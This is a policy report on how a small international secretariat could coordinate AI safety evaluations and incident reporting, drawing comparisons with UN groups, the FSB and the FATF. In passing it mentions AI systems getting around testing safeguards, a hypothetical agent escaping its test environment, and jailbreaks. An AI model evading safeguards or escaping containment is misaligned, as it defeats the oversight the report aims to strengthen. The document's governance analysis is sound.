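# International coordinating secretariats for AI safety evaluation and incident sharing

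## What is a coordinating secretariat, and what would one do for AI safety?

A secretariat is the permanent staff that serves a group of states or organisations. It convenes their meetings, keeps their records, circulates information among them and follows up their decisions. The treaties on wetlands and chemical weapons, for example, each have one. Governments have begun to ask for the results of safety evaluations of advanced AI and for reports of AI incidents and near misses, but no secretariat exists to handle this information. Safety evaluations are structured tests of what an AI system can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. Incidents are events in which an AI system caused harm, and near misses are events in which one could have caused harm but did not.

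The companies that build frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time) hold most of this information, and government institutes and private testers hold the rest. In September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched an appeal for more openness. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) refers to recent cases in which AI systems got around testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities. Its demands include shared reporting of serious incidents and considering whether to create a new international institution (quoted in Asianet Newsable, *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*, 2026).

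A full institution needs a budget and a good deal of negotiation. A secretariat without its own funding is smaller and relies on staff and money from others. Whether it could be useful among competing developers and rival states depends on what it would have to do.

### The ordinary work of a secretariat

A secretariat has two main duties, according to a UN Environment Programme (UNEP) glossary for treaty negotiators. It arranges and services the meetings of an agreement's governing body, and it helps the parties coordinate how they carry out the agreement. *Article 7* of the Vienna Convention, which protects the ozone layer, lists the functions of that treaty's secretariat. It services meetings, prepares and transmits reports based on information from the parties, coordinates with other international bodies, reports on its own activities and does whatever else the parties assign to it.

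The Arms Trade Treaty, which covers the trade in conventional weapons, gives its secretariat similar duties. The secretariat receives and distributes national reports, matches offers of help with requests for it, supports the conference of member states and keeps the list of contact points. A contact point is the named office in each country (or, for AI, each company) that sends and receives reports. Keeping the list current matters because a warning sent to an outdated contact may go unread.

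A secretariat's mandate, the formal decision on what it may do, for whom and on what subjects, limits its work but leaves it a lot of discretion. *Towards a Secretariat for the Arms Trade Treaty* (Atwood, 2014), which the Swiss foreign ministry requested, describes a range from passive offices, which keep strictly to their listed tasks, to activist ones, which involve themselves in carrying out the treaty. An office's place in that range also depends on its resources, how its director interprets the job and how much the members trust it. The small units that support the treaties on landmines and biological weapons both began with narrow mandates and took on more work as member states asked for it.

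These units remained tiny. Atwood counted three staff for the biological weapons unit and a little over four for the landmine unit, compared with about 20 for the Ramsar Convention on wetlands, and he thought five or fewer would be enough for the Arms Trade Treaty. Those figures are from 2014, and the arms control units mostly handle diplomatic paperwork. Staff who had to compare test results on AI models would need scarcer and better-paid skills, so the units' headcounts are probably a better guide for AI than their costs.

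A secretariat can remind a member that its report is late, but it cannot make binding rules or penalise members as a regulator can. Nor does it normally check whether the report is true, as an inspectorate would. *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compares several existing institutions along these lines. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities, and the International Civil Aviation Organization employs auditors who examine its member countries. A scientific panel such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) collects, verifies and summarises research in long assessments. The institution most similar to an AI secretariat in this comparison is the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, through which cybersecurity teams around the world share knowledge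 and set standards.

The title "secretariat" is a poor guide to what a body does. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention (text at acts.co.za), the Technical Secretariat carries out verification measures as well as providing administrative support, so it is also an inspectorate. Readers of a proposal for "an AI secretariat" therefore need to check which functions it lists.

### Three ways to have no budget

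International bodies with a steady income usually get it from assessed contributions, which members owe under an agreed scale. Donors choose whether to make voluntary contributions, and can earmark them by specifying how the money must be used. The phrase "without its own funding" can describe three quite different arrangements.

In the simplest arrangement, officials from one member, or from several members in turn, do the secretariat's tasks on top of their own work, without charging for it. The British agriculture ministry did this for the International Whaling Commission in its early years. The arrangement is quick to set up, but it suits only a short list of tasks, and other members may come to distrust the one that keeps the files.

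Alternatively, an existing organisation or government can host the secretariat, carrying its costs and providing its legal identity, offices, payroll or staff. The landmine unit has been based in a demining centre in Geneva since 2001, and Ramsar's staff are legally employees of the International Union for Conservation of Nature. The draft UN cybercrime convention, in the text on the Cyber Policy Portal, directs the UN Secretary-General to provide the secretariat services. AI already has an example in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment that lists its secretariat under the UK AI Security Institute. Atwood has reservations about hosting because outsiders confuse the secretariat with its host, nobody can be sure how long the host's commitment will last, and one state may seem to have undue influence.

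The remaining option is for a secretariat to rely on donations and on staff seconded from other organizations, which keep paying their salaries. The landmine unit has relied mainly on voluntary funding, and Atwood lists the effects: revenue is unpredictable from year to year, some members benefit without paying, donors' preferences change, and staff spend their time raising funds. He concluded that voluntary funding was probably not a realistic option for the Arms Trade Treaty, except to get it started. But that treaty is permanent and has reporting duties, and a pilot scheme for AI would be closer to the start-up phase, where he thought voluntary funding might work.

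In practice, funding arrangements are mixed. The landmine unit combined a host with voluntary contributions, while assessed contributions paid for the treaty's formal meetings. Starting from the absence of money is also open to objection. A former OECD chief of staff, writing in IPS Journal in October 2026, wants governments to decide on the body's tasks first and then supply the money and skilled staff those tasks require. That order seems right, whatever one concludes about the budget.

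### What an AI secretariat would coordinate

Proposals for an AI safety secretariat give it three tasks: making safety evaluations comparable, receiving and passing on incident reports, and circulating warnings and methods. One argument for a central office is that it reduces the number of links between participants. Twenty developers, evaluators and governments would need 190 links to deal with one another directly (20 × 19 ÷ 2), but only twenty to deal through one office.

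To make evaluations comparable, somebody has to coordinate which tests evaluators use, the conditions under which they run them and how they report the results. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, note that rewording a prompt can significantly change how a system performs. Two institutes can therefore publish different scores for the same model without either having made a mistake. The UK AI Security Institute's post *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that before evaluators compare results, they have to consider the settings used to generate a model's answers and the criteria for scoring them.

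The results themselves are scattered among developers, national evaluation institutes (government bodies that test advanced AI) and independent testers. In September 2023 Gruetzemacher and colleagues could list only six outside organisations that tested for large-scale risks. They judged that just one of them, the RAND Corporation, had a strong record of objective research, and that the others had strong ties to the developers whose systems they tested. They expected several losses if the number of testers grew without coordination:

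- Testers would duplicate one another's work on a popular risk, such as deception, and leave others, such as long-horizon planning, untested.
- Developers would shop around for the evaluator with the laxest standards.
- Governments could point to the least demanding standard available when they wrote their own rules.

A secretariat could reduce duplication by keeping a register of who is testing what. It could do much less to stop shopping around for evaluators, because that requires the authority to assign evaluators or reject their work. Governments and companies that met at France's invitation in November 2026 backed a public directory of non-sensitive results, but Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French communiqué set no timetable. Even a complete directory would not certify anything as safe, and Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK institute as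 saying that evaluations cannot yet do so.

*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) workshop, distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. Incident reporting is a formal notice, typically from a company to a designated authority, within a set time after the event. Incident response is containing the damage and recovering from it. Information sharing is a continuing exchange of safety knowledge in all directions, not triggered by any particular event.

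Incident reports need coordinating after the national authority has been notified. A secretariat would receive each report from an authority or a company, put it into common categories and pass it to the contact points that need it. At present the developer has the logs and the detailed explanation, and a national authority has only what the developer must file or chooses to file. In October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a voluntary cross-border pilot for sharing incident reports, to supplement safety information that comes largely from developers. According to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026), it would cover near misses as well as failures and start with shared incident categories and secure reporting.

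Without such a step, companies would miss patterns across incidents. Suppose an AI agent gets out of its test environment at one company and does no harm. The engineers there may treat it as a local bug. If the same thing has happened at four companies in three countries, it looks much more like a general weakness, but nobody can know that while each company keeps separate records. A secretariat would not contain an incident in progress, though. The NIST slides warn against assuming that a duty to report can replace the capacity to respond.

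The last task, circulating warnings and methods, is what the slides call information sharing. A secretariat might share news of a jailbreak (an input that gets a model past its safeguards), a sign that someone is trying to steal a model, or a better technique for finding out what a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, already runs channels for sharing information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern, but it takes no part in mandatory incident reporting. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found in 2023 that evaluators outside such channels depended on personal contacts, academic publications and haphazard searches through preprints. This is slow, and the delay is probably worst for those with the fewest contacts, such as a new institute in a country without a frontier developer.

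A warning detailed enough to help defenders may also help attackers, so wider circulation is not always better. According to AISI's summary, the Canadian AI Safety Institute recommends openness about an evaluation's purpose and method but would withhold material such as biological or cyber test sets and insights into jailbreaks. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest using both private and public channels for this reason. The NIST slides point out that an information-sharing scheme can also trigger reporting obligations by accident. A company that discloses a weakness to colleagues and finds that this counted as notifying its regulator will be slower to share next time. An office that handled both information sharing and regulatory reporting would need to keep the two intakes separate, and its mandate would have to provide for that from the start.

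### How the idea developed

In July 2023, Mulgan, Malone and colleagues proposed a body with six activities in *The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023*. The first was a standardised global database of incidents, which would record a system's purpose, its uses and details of its training and evaluation. The others were a registry of the most consequential AI systems, a shared body of data on the field, working groups on AI's effects, policy options for governments and an annual report. They modelled the body on the IPCC but wanted it to work much faster. Running the database is work for a secretariat, and the annual report is work for a scientific panel. The registry is closer to regulation, since it would ideally set rules for access to models. The article does not discuss who would pay for the body.

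The consortium that Gruetzemacher and colleagues proposed later that year would be more directly involved in testing. It would act as an intermediary between developers, evaluators and governments, set standards quickly, and advise regulators, partly by certifying evaluators. It might also decide which evaluator tested which model. They considered funding it through developer fees or government subsidies, but did not settle the question. Subsidies had the drawback that the threat of cuts could push the consortium into decisions against its will. They also considered the formula used by CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, where states contribute according to national income but have one vote each.

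The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings among scientists, produced the *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024). It proposes that each state create an authority able to detect and respond to AI incidents. An international body would then bring these authorities together to work on incident reporting, model registration and contingency plans. The statement describes this body as an "initial coordination mechanism", which could later set standards and help enforce them, for instance by making market access conditional on compliance. The statement also calls for large international funds for safety research but includes no budget for the body itself.

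That design requires suitable authorities to bring together, and an article in IPS Journal questions whether they exist. It argues that the Basel Committee of banking supervisors works because its members have roughly the same responsibilities at home, whereas few countries have an AI ministry, and those ministries cannot investigate or sanction companies. The objection is weaker against a secretariat than against a supervisor, since a contact point needs only a competent official and a secure line. But without investigative powers, that official may have less information to send. Most later proposals would grant more power. Scholefield and colleagues, for example, recommend a treaty under which a network of national institutes could pause the development of a model.

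Several bodies now do part of this work. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) develops common testing methods among its ten members. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports that the United Kingdom coordinates the network. The Frontier Model Forum circulates threat information within the industry, and the UK AI Security Institute provides the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report. The OECD tracks national AI policies, and its secretary-general stressed coordinated incident reporting at a session recorded in Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). At the United Nations, an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI issued a brief on loss of human control in September 2026, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call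 to control frontier AI models* (2026). The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, described in Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, brought all 193 member states together in Geneva in July.

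## How do United Nations bodies coordinate without their own budget?

Many UN agencies work on the same subjects under different mandates. They form inter-agency groups to keep track of one another's work. These groups have little or no money and borrow their staff. UN-Oceans, UN-Energy, UN-Water and the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI are useful comparisons for an AI secretariat. All four began under the High-level Committee on Programmes, where senior officials from across the UN coordinate policy. The committee is part of the Chief Executives Board, which brings together the heads of the UN's organisations under the Secretary-General.

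The members of these groups are agencies, and most agencies answer to their own governing body, where governments approve their mandate and budget. A coordinating group cannot overrule those governments. When a UN committee discussed the Board's work in 2025, one delegation objected to imposing system-wide approaches on UN organisations (United Nations, 2025).

### Who supplies the staff and the money

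UN-Oceans coordinates the marine work of UN organisations and the International Seabed Authority. Under the United Nations' *Terms of reference for UN-Oceans*, it does this "within existing resources". The General Assembly set these current rules in December 2013. The Division for Ocean Affairs and the Law of the Sea, part of the UN legal office, does the secretarial work. It calls meetings, writes the minutes and background papers, passes messages between members and maintains the website.

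Members of UN-Oceans elect a chair at each meeting, and that chair cannot run the next one. They decide by consensus and have to meet in person only once a year, preferably in New York alongside an existing UN consultation on the oceans. The group can ask members to share their plans, contribute to the Secretary-General's annual reports on the oceans and join temporary assignments, but it cannot make an agency change a programme.

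The UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs (DESA) is the secretariat for both UN-Energy and UN-Water, according to the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *Report of the High-level Committee on Programmes at its fiftieth session* (2025). By 2012 both groups had chairs with the rank of agency head, which gave them more senior and steadier leadership than UN-Oceans. Less is publicly documented about UN-Energy than about UN-Water. UN-Energy sends progress reports to the High-level Committee on Programmes, and since 2021 it has collected Energy Compacts, which are voluntary clean energy pledges from governments, companies and other organisations.

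UN-Water coordinates the UN's work on water and sanitation. Over 30 UN organisations run programmes in this area, but none works only on water, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 30 September* (2025). The group had 36 members and 52 outside partners by October 2025. Donors give it some money through an inter-agency trust fund, as the United Nations' *Ten Years of SDG 6 and the Path to 2030+* (2026) acknowledges. UN-Water's members and partners jointly produced that report, which reviews progress on the UN's water goal. In 2024 UN-Water led work on the first UN-wide strategy for water and sanitation, which the General Assembly had requested.

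The trust fund may explain why UN-Water can take on larger joint products than UN-Oceans. Another possible reason is that no agency regards water as its own area, whereas in ocean policy the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) has fisheries and the International Maritime Organization has shipping. The two groups differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of money.

The AI group depends on two lead agencies, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the UN's education, science and culture agency (UNESCO). The committee set it up under them as a temporary body in October 2020. The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *HLCP Inter-Agency Working Group on Artificial Intelligence (2020-2025)* lists its four tasks: exchanging information inside the UN, building the UN's own skills, adding to existing efforts and helping agencies cooperate on training for member states. In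 2022 the group produced ten ethical principles for the UN's own use of AI, followed by a white paper on AI governance in 2024 and then the UN AI Resource Hub, a searchable directory of the UN's AI projects. None of the group's four tasks involves testing frontier models or receiving incident reports.

| Group | Staff and money | Who sets the agenda | What it may ask of members | Main products |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
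| UN-Oceans | UN legal office; existing resources only | Members by consensus, within terms set by the General Assembly | Share plans, contribute to reports, join temporary assignments | Work programmes, meeting reports, input to annual UN reports |
| UN-Energy | DESA | Members, with a senior chair | Voluntary contributions to joint work | Progress reports, Energy Compacts |
| UN-Water | DESA, plus a voluntary trust fund | Members, with a senior chair, and requests from the General Assembly | Voluntary contributions to joint work | UN-wide water strategy (2024), ten-year review (2026) |
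| AI working group | ITU and UNESCO | The two lead agencies, with committee approval until October 2025 | Project details and contributions to drafts | Ethical principles (2022), white paper (2024), Resource Hub |

### One joint paper, from request to publication

The white paper on AI governance shows how well this arrangement can work. In October 2023 the committee and its counterpart for management asked the AI group for an initial draft by the end of the year and a full one by the committee's next session, in March 2024. The group met both deadlines. More than 40 UN bodies contributed, and ITU and UNESCO combined their material into one text, according to the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *Report of the High-level Committee on Programmes at its forty-seventh session* (2024). Preliminary findings reached the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI in December 2023, while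 that body was still working on its recommendations.

In March 2024 the committee approved the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *United Nations System White Paper on AI Governance* (2024), subject to final comments. A further round of consultation ended on 16 April, the approval date given on the paper. An unedited version dated 2 May was available before the edited official version came out in November. The agencies therefore took about six months to agree on a text, which is quick for 40 organisations, and the UN took about seven months more to issue the official version. That delay does little harm to a policy paper, but a warning about a flaw in an AI model would have to be issued much sooner.

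The paper was probably easy to agree on because it required little of anyone. It analysed existing institutions and rules, including more than 50 international instruments that could apply to AI. Deciding what the agencies should do together next was harder, and the work slowed down at that stage.

In March 2024 the committee had also asked the group to propose ways of improving coordination. ITU and UNESCO presented their proposal in October, promising dedicated resources of their own and inviting other members to contribute. The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *Report of the High-level Committee on Programmes at its forty-eighth session* (2024) records strong support for the group but no offers of money in reply. Members wanted fewer activities and more detail about the tools the group planned to build. They also asked how the plan fitted with the Global Digital Compact, which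 governments had adopted two weeks earlier. The compact proposed a new office to coordinate the UN's digital work, and the agencies did not want to duplicate it.

The mandate was also in dispute, because some of the planned activities were operational or involved working with member states, and members thought these belonged in other forums. The committee sent the proposal back for more consultation and approved a revised version in March 2025, a year after its original request. By then, five months of the group's twelve-month extension had passed.

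An official cannot commit a UN agency to work that its governing body has not authorised, so a joint plan tends to shrink to what every member is already allowed to do, even if no agency vetoes anything. Representatives of AI companies and national institutes would have the same difficulty, since they would need a board or a minister to approve any new commitment.

In October 2025 the committee ended the group's mandate as one of its subgroups, on the grounds that these are temporary and serve internal coordination. Members still wanted the work to continue, so ITU and UNESCO kept the group going as a stand-alone body and act as its secretariat. ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026) states that the group reaches more than 60 UN bodies. It also notes that ITU has requested more funding for its AI activities in general.

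A willing host therefore kept the group going after its formal mandate ended. But members and hosts can also easily cut this kind of work. UN bodies facing budget cuts have reported scaling back cross-cutting work, according to *51st Session of the High Level Committee on Management*, an account by FICSA, a federation of UN staff associations.

### What inspectors found at UN-Oceans

The General Assembly invited the Joint Inspection Unit, the UN's independent oversight body, to review UN-Oceans in 2012. The resulting report, *Evaluation of UN-Oceans* (Zahran and Inomata, 2012), mapped what the group's 14 member organisations had done on oceans and coasts over the previous five years. It found that 83% of these activities were in line with the Millennium Development Goals, but only 55% were in line with the plan that governments had agreed at the 2002 Johannesburg summit on sustainable development.

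Those percentages describe the agencies' own programmes. They do not show what UN-Oceans added, because the agencies might have done the same work without it. The inspectors' judgement on staffing is more useful for designing a secretariat: they considered a small dedicated team indispensable. They made five recommendations:

- Each country should have a national focal point on oceans, to keep its positions consistent across UN meetings.
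- UN-Oceans should revise its terms of reference and review them every three to four years.
- The governing bodies of the member organisations should direct their agency heads to find resources for a small dedicated secretariat, by 2013 at the latest.
- The group should have written procedures for decisions, membership, meetings and reporting.
- UN-Oceans, UN-Energy and UN-Water should formally coordinate with one another under the High-level Committee on Programmes.

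The agencies' comments in the United Nations' *Evaluation of UN-Oceans* (2012) supported most of this. They agreed that dedicated staff were indispensable, but some complained that the inspectors had given little information on annual costs, and doubted that the benefits to their own mandates would justify the expense. Those agencies also feared that a more formal body would be less flexible, and warned that they might have to reconsider whether UN-Oceans was still cost-effective for them.

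DESA volunteered to run the secretariat. FAO backed the recommendation and offered, as its contribution, to continue providing the secretariat for the UN Atlas of the Oceans. The recommendation was hard to carry out as written because it depended on separate decisions by the members' governing bodies, each of which would be paying for a service that mostly benefited the others.

In December 2013, the UN General Assembly's broad resolution *Oceans and the law of the sea* (2013) gave the work to the ocean affairs division rather than creating a dedicated secretariat. Governments adopted the new terms of reference and clearer rules for meetings and reporting that the inspectors had wanted, but departed from their recommendations in other respects. The draft terms of 2012 had allowed for a chair at the level of an agency head, but under the final version the chair changes at every meeting. UN-Energy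 and UN-Water may attend as observers, a much weaker link than the inspectors had recommended.

Founders of an AI secretariat should secure its staff before launching it, because members can agree that the work needs a dedicated team and still decline to pay for one.

### How a weak body can work through others

Political scientists use the term "orchestration" for one way of governing without much power. *International Organizations as Orchestrators* (Abbott, Genschel, Snidal and Zangl, 2015) describes the roles of orchestrator, intermediary and target. The orchestrator, usually an international organisation, wants to change the behaviour of targets such as companies or governments but cannot do so directly. It finds willing intermediaries who share its aims and supports them with advice, money, public endorsement or a place to meet. The intermediaries then try to change the targets' behaviour.

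UNEP used this approach with the Global Reporting Initiative, which issues guidelines for companies on disclosing their environmental effects. UNEP had no authority over companies, but it could help the initiative get started and lend it credibility. Orchestration differs from delegation, where an organisation gives an agent a task and keeps formal control over the agent. An orchestrator has no such control, and its intermediaries can stop cooperating.

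The theory has six conditions that make an organisation more likely to orchestrate:

- It lacks the authority or resources to reach its goals directly.
- Intermediaries are available that have similar goals and abilities it lacks.
- Others in the field accept it as the central organisation on the subject.
- Its structure and culture encourage staff to take the initiative.
- Its member states disagree about goals, which makes stronger action difficult.
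- Its member states do not supervise it closely.

These predictions are about when organisations will orchestrate, not whether they will succeed. Orchestrating and succeeding at it both require willing and capable intermediaries, since an orchestrator can do very little without them.

The four UN groups only partly fit the theory. Agencies act as intermediaries when they help countries manage water or energy, but they are also targets, because the groups exist to make the agencies work together. All four groups lack authority, so that condition of the theory cannot explain the differences between them. The availability of willing intermediaries explains more. UN-Water has dozens of members and partners that contribute to its reports, whereas some UN-Oceans members weighed its cost against their own mandates and considered whether to stay.

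The AI group's central position became less secure when the Global Digital Compact proposed another coordinating office. It strengthened somewhat in 2025, when the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to draw on the group in supporting the new UN panel and dialogue on AI. The group's lead agencies also have their own AI programmes and a reason to take the initiative. UN-Oceans, by contrast, has a chair for only one meeting at a time, and since 2013 it has worked under terms that governments wrote and has reported to them annually. All this is consistent with the theory, but also with the simpler explanation that a group does more when it has a committed host or some money.

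### When secretariats gain influence of their own

Even a secretariat with a modest mandate can affect what its members do. Biermann and Siebenhüner's *Managers of Global Change* (2009) examines nine international environmental bureaucracies for influence on what people knew about a problem, how negotiations ran and countries' ability to act. Formal powers and resources explained less of the variation in influence than one might expect. The type of problem mattered more, as did the staff's expertise, leadership and ways of working.

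The ozone secretariat was small, but governments trusted it as a neutral and expert adviser. The climate secretariat was much larger and also had expert staff. But because governments disagreed sharply about who should bear the cost of cutting emissions, they limited it to technical support and gave it little room for initiative.

Jinnah's *Post-Treaty Politics* (2014) argues that a secretariat has more influence when governments have not yet settled what they want and when few other bodies could do its job. For instance, governments had seen climate change mainly as a threat to wildlife and ecosystems, and the secretariat of the biodiversity convention helped persuade them that healthy ecosystems could also help countries deal with it.

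By Jinnah's second test, the secretarial work of UN-Oceans gives its host little influence. DESA offered to do the same job, and many other UN offices could arrange meetings and maintain a website. The UN's record of its AI projects would be harder to replace. ITU's annual survey listed 406 projects in 2024 and 729 in 2025, and ITU describes it as the UN system's only comprehensive directory of its kind. Still, both books deal mainly with permanent offices that had paid staff. A secretariat that relies on borrowed staff time would probably find it harder to build the expertise that gave those offices their influence.

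### Which conditions AI developers and institutes would meet

An AI safety secretariat would need intermediaries because it would have no authority over developers and could not run tests itself. National evaluation institutes are the best candidates because they have technical staff and a public-safety purpose, and those in NAAIMES already work together on testing methods. But each belongs to a government and may need permission to share sensitive information. The secretariat could therefore rely on them more for help with methods than for test results.

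Developers easily meet the condition on ability. Whether they share a secretariat's goals depends on the subject. They have good reason to cooperate against outside threats, such as attempts to steal a model, but less reason to report faults in their own products. Like the UN agencies, they would be both intermediaries and targets, but they would have more at stake, because a company that lists its safety failures may lose customers, while an agency loses nothing by listing its AI projects in a directory.

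The condition about being the central organisation is not currently met, because NAAIMES, the Frontier Model Forum, the OECD and the UN already share the field and a new office would have no special claim to it. A new office could still become the accepted place for one narrow task the others do not perform, such as matching incident reports from different companies.

The secretariat would also have little to offer large developers in return at first. They do not need a small office's money, and its endorsement would mean little until it had a reputation. They might value information about what had gone wrong elsewhere, but the secretariat would have none until others contributed it. A new institute with few contacts would gain more from the start than a large developer would.

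Disagreements between governments may be a reason to start with a modest office. Even so, governments will probably supervise it closely, because test results can reveal weaknesses that matter to national security. In that respect it would be more like the climate secretariat than the ozone secretariat.

Jinnah's conditions are more encouraging. Governments have not yet agreed on the shared incident categories that Singapore proposed, so an office that drafted a workable reporting form now could influence practice for years. In the longer term, its influence would come from holding comparable records from several developers rather than from organising meetings, which almost any ministry or agency could do.

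## How do secretariats hosted by another organisation or run by one government work?

UN inter-agency groups rely on a few officials' spare time. Several other international bodies have little money of their own but receive more substantial support from a host or a government. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators, and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards for fighting money laundering, are both housed in larger organisations. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has a host and a trust fund for donations. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which governments agree on conditions for nuclear exports, has no secretariat and relies on a Japanese diplomatic mission.

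By contrast, the member states of the Biological Weapons Convention owe assessed contributions for the small unit that supports the treaty, but in 2017 the unit almost ran out of money to pay its staff.

### The Financial Stability Board: a host that pays for nearly everything

The FSB's secretariat works in Basel at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks. In the year to March 2026, the secretariat had an average of 38 staff and cost 15.2 million Swiss francs (CHF). The FSB has no assets or revenue. The accounts of the FSB (2026) show that the BIS paid CHF 14.9 million of the cost, or 98%, and that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the Hong Kong Monetary Authority covered the rest. The full cost is higher, because the accounts leave out the offices, computers, accounting and personnel services that the BIS provides free of charge.

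Recorded spending came to about CHF 400,000 per staff member. Some of that reflects the host's pay rules, which a secretariat takes on when it joins the host's payroll. For example, the BIS refunds the income tax that American staff owe on their salaries. The refunds cost CHF 1.6 million that year, more than travel and all other administrative spending combined.

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) pays for the secretariat of the Financial Stability Board (FSB) but does not choose its head. Under the *Charter of the Financial Stability Board* (2012), the Plenary, which includes all FSB members, appoints the Secretary General for a renewable five-year term on the Chair's proposal. Most staff come from member authorities and sign contracts with the BIS, but they owe their duty to the FSB alone. The charter also requires enough permanent staff to preserve institutional memory, which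 a secretariat staffed only by short-term secondees would lose every few years.

The funding agreement runs for five years at a time, and the current term ends in January 2028. Either side can leave then with a year's notice. The charter gave a committee the job of finding other income to supplement the BIS money. Fourteen years later the BIS still pays almost everything, probably because members have little reason to find a second funder while the BIS is reliable.

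The charter creates no legal obligations. Members promise to implement international financial standards and to let other members review their progress, and the FSB describes its methods as "moral suasion and peer pressure". According to an FSB handbook (2014), the reviews examine whether members have implemented the standards and whether the standards are working. Peer pressure is more effective than it sounds because the Plenary is made up of central bank governors, heads of regulators, deputy finance ministers and their immediate deputies, who can change the rules at home or at least start the process. Few AI safety officials have comparable powers.

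### The Financial Action Task Force: a host that charges for its services

The secretariat of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sits at the OECD's headquarters in Paris. The FATF's remit covers money laundering, terrorist financing and the financing of weapons of mass destruction, as ministers reaffirmed in the *Mandate of the Financial Action Task Force* (2019). It has no founding treaty and its recommendations are not binding, according to a legal commentary on the *Financial Action Task Force Mandate 2012-2020*.

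According to the FATF's annual report (2025), its secretariat had 68 staff in June 2024, eight of them seconded or loaned by governments. Its budget for 2024 was 14.3 million. The report does not give the currency, but AML Intelligence's *FATF grows its budget by €1M to €12.9M last year* (2023) gives an earlier budget in euros. Unlike the BIS, the OECD charges the secretariat it hosts for overheads, which came to 944,000 in 2024. Members pay annual fees based on the size of their economies, and voluntary contributions for particular projects make up 34% of the budget.

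The FATF secretariat therefore has its own funding, but its members found the mix of sources too uncertain for planning and staffing, and in April 2024 their ministers agreed to increase the core budget. The Executive Secretary, who runs the office, is chosen through an open competition among candidates from member countries and answers to the Plenary. The Plenary appoints a President from among the members' senior officials for a two-year term.

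The FATF's main lesson for AI is that a secretariat can rely on people it does not employ for much of its work. Governments lend it the experts who carry out its main task, and South Korea and the city of Busan pay for its entire training institute.

### How governments evaluate one another

In a mutual evaluation, officials from several countries examine another country's defences against money laundering and terrorist financing. The FATF and nine regional bodies use the same standards and procedures for more than 200 countries and territories. The process has seven main steps:

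1. Governments put forward experts in finance, law and law enforcement, and the FATF trains them as assessors. By mid-2024 it had trained 209 for the new round of evaluations. Of these, 126 came from its own members, 68 from members of the regional bodies and 15 from the IMF and the World Bank.
2. A team of assessors checks whether the country has the laws, regulations and institutions that the standards require. The FATF calls this technical compliance.
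3. The team visits the country and judges whether the system produces results, such as successful investigations. The FATF calls this effectiveness.
4. The assessors draft a report with ratings, and the secretariat and other countries comment on it.
5. The Plenary of the FATF or of the regional body discusses the report and approves it.
6. Other bodies in the network, including their secretariats, can raise concerns about quality or consistency before publication.
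7. The country reports on its progress, and its ratings can go up or down. In the year to June 2024, follow-up reports on eight FATF members led to 40 upgrades and two downgrades.

The FATF's secretariat has 68 staff, too few to evaluate 200 countries by itself. Regional bodies carried out almost 80% of the evaluations in the last round, and countries that want to join the FATF have to commit to supplying experts and assessors. The secretariat trains the assessors and keeps their reports consistent. The arrangement looks cheap partly because governments pay for the experts' time.

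In peer assessment, officials may be reluctant to judge other countries harshly because their own will be assessed later. The network's common procedures and the check before publication reduce this risk but probably do not remove it.

The process is also slow. The last round of evaluations used a method from 2013, and about 20 were still unfinished in June 2024. A country's banking laws may change little between visits, but an AI developer can release several models in a year. An AI secretariat could also use trained assessors from other members, but it would need a much shorter cycle.

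### Why countries fear the FATF's lists

Countries with serious weaknesses go to a separate review group, which agrees an action plan with them. The FATF then puts them on its grey list, a public list of jurisdictions under increased monitoring. The FATF approved Kuwait's evaluation in the year to June 2024. It added Kuwait to the grey list at a later plenary, as Asianet Newsable's *FATF plenary in Mexico City declares war on global fraud epidemic* reports.

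The black list is for the most serious cases, which in June 2024 were North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. The FATF urges all countries to apply enhanced due diligence to the countries on this list, meaning closer checks on customers and transactions (FATF, 2025). For the most serious of these, it also calls for countermeasures to protect the financial system.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) cannot fine a country or block a payment. National regulators turn its calls for action into requirements for banks, and a bank that ignores them risks trouble with its regulator. A blacklisted government can refuse to deal with the secretariat, but its citizens and companies will still find it harder to move money abroad.

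The grey list works more through reputation, since the FATF does not ask for enhanced due diligence against the countries on it. In its annual report, the FATF argues that leaving the list restores a country's standing as a safe place to do business and helps attract investment. But the FATF is judging its own tool, and the grateful quotations it prints from officials in Uganda and the Cayman Islands are hardly independent evidence. It is more convincing that eight countries and territories completed the major reforms in their action plans and left the list between July 2023 and June 2024, while five joined it.

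The FATF's pressure works less well on large economies, because they are harder to isolate and other countries have more to lose by treating them as risky. The FATF reviewed its members' rules for accountants, lawyers, estate agents and company service providers, whom criminals can use to hide money. Seven members, which together produce more than half of the world's GDP, scored below 50% for compliance. An AI scheme would face this problem from the start, because the leading developers are based in the United States and China.

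### The IPCC: a host and a voluntary trust fund

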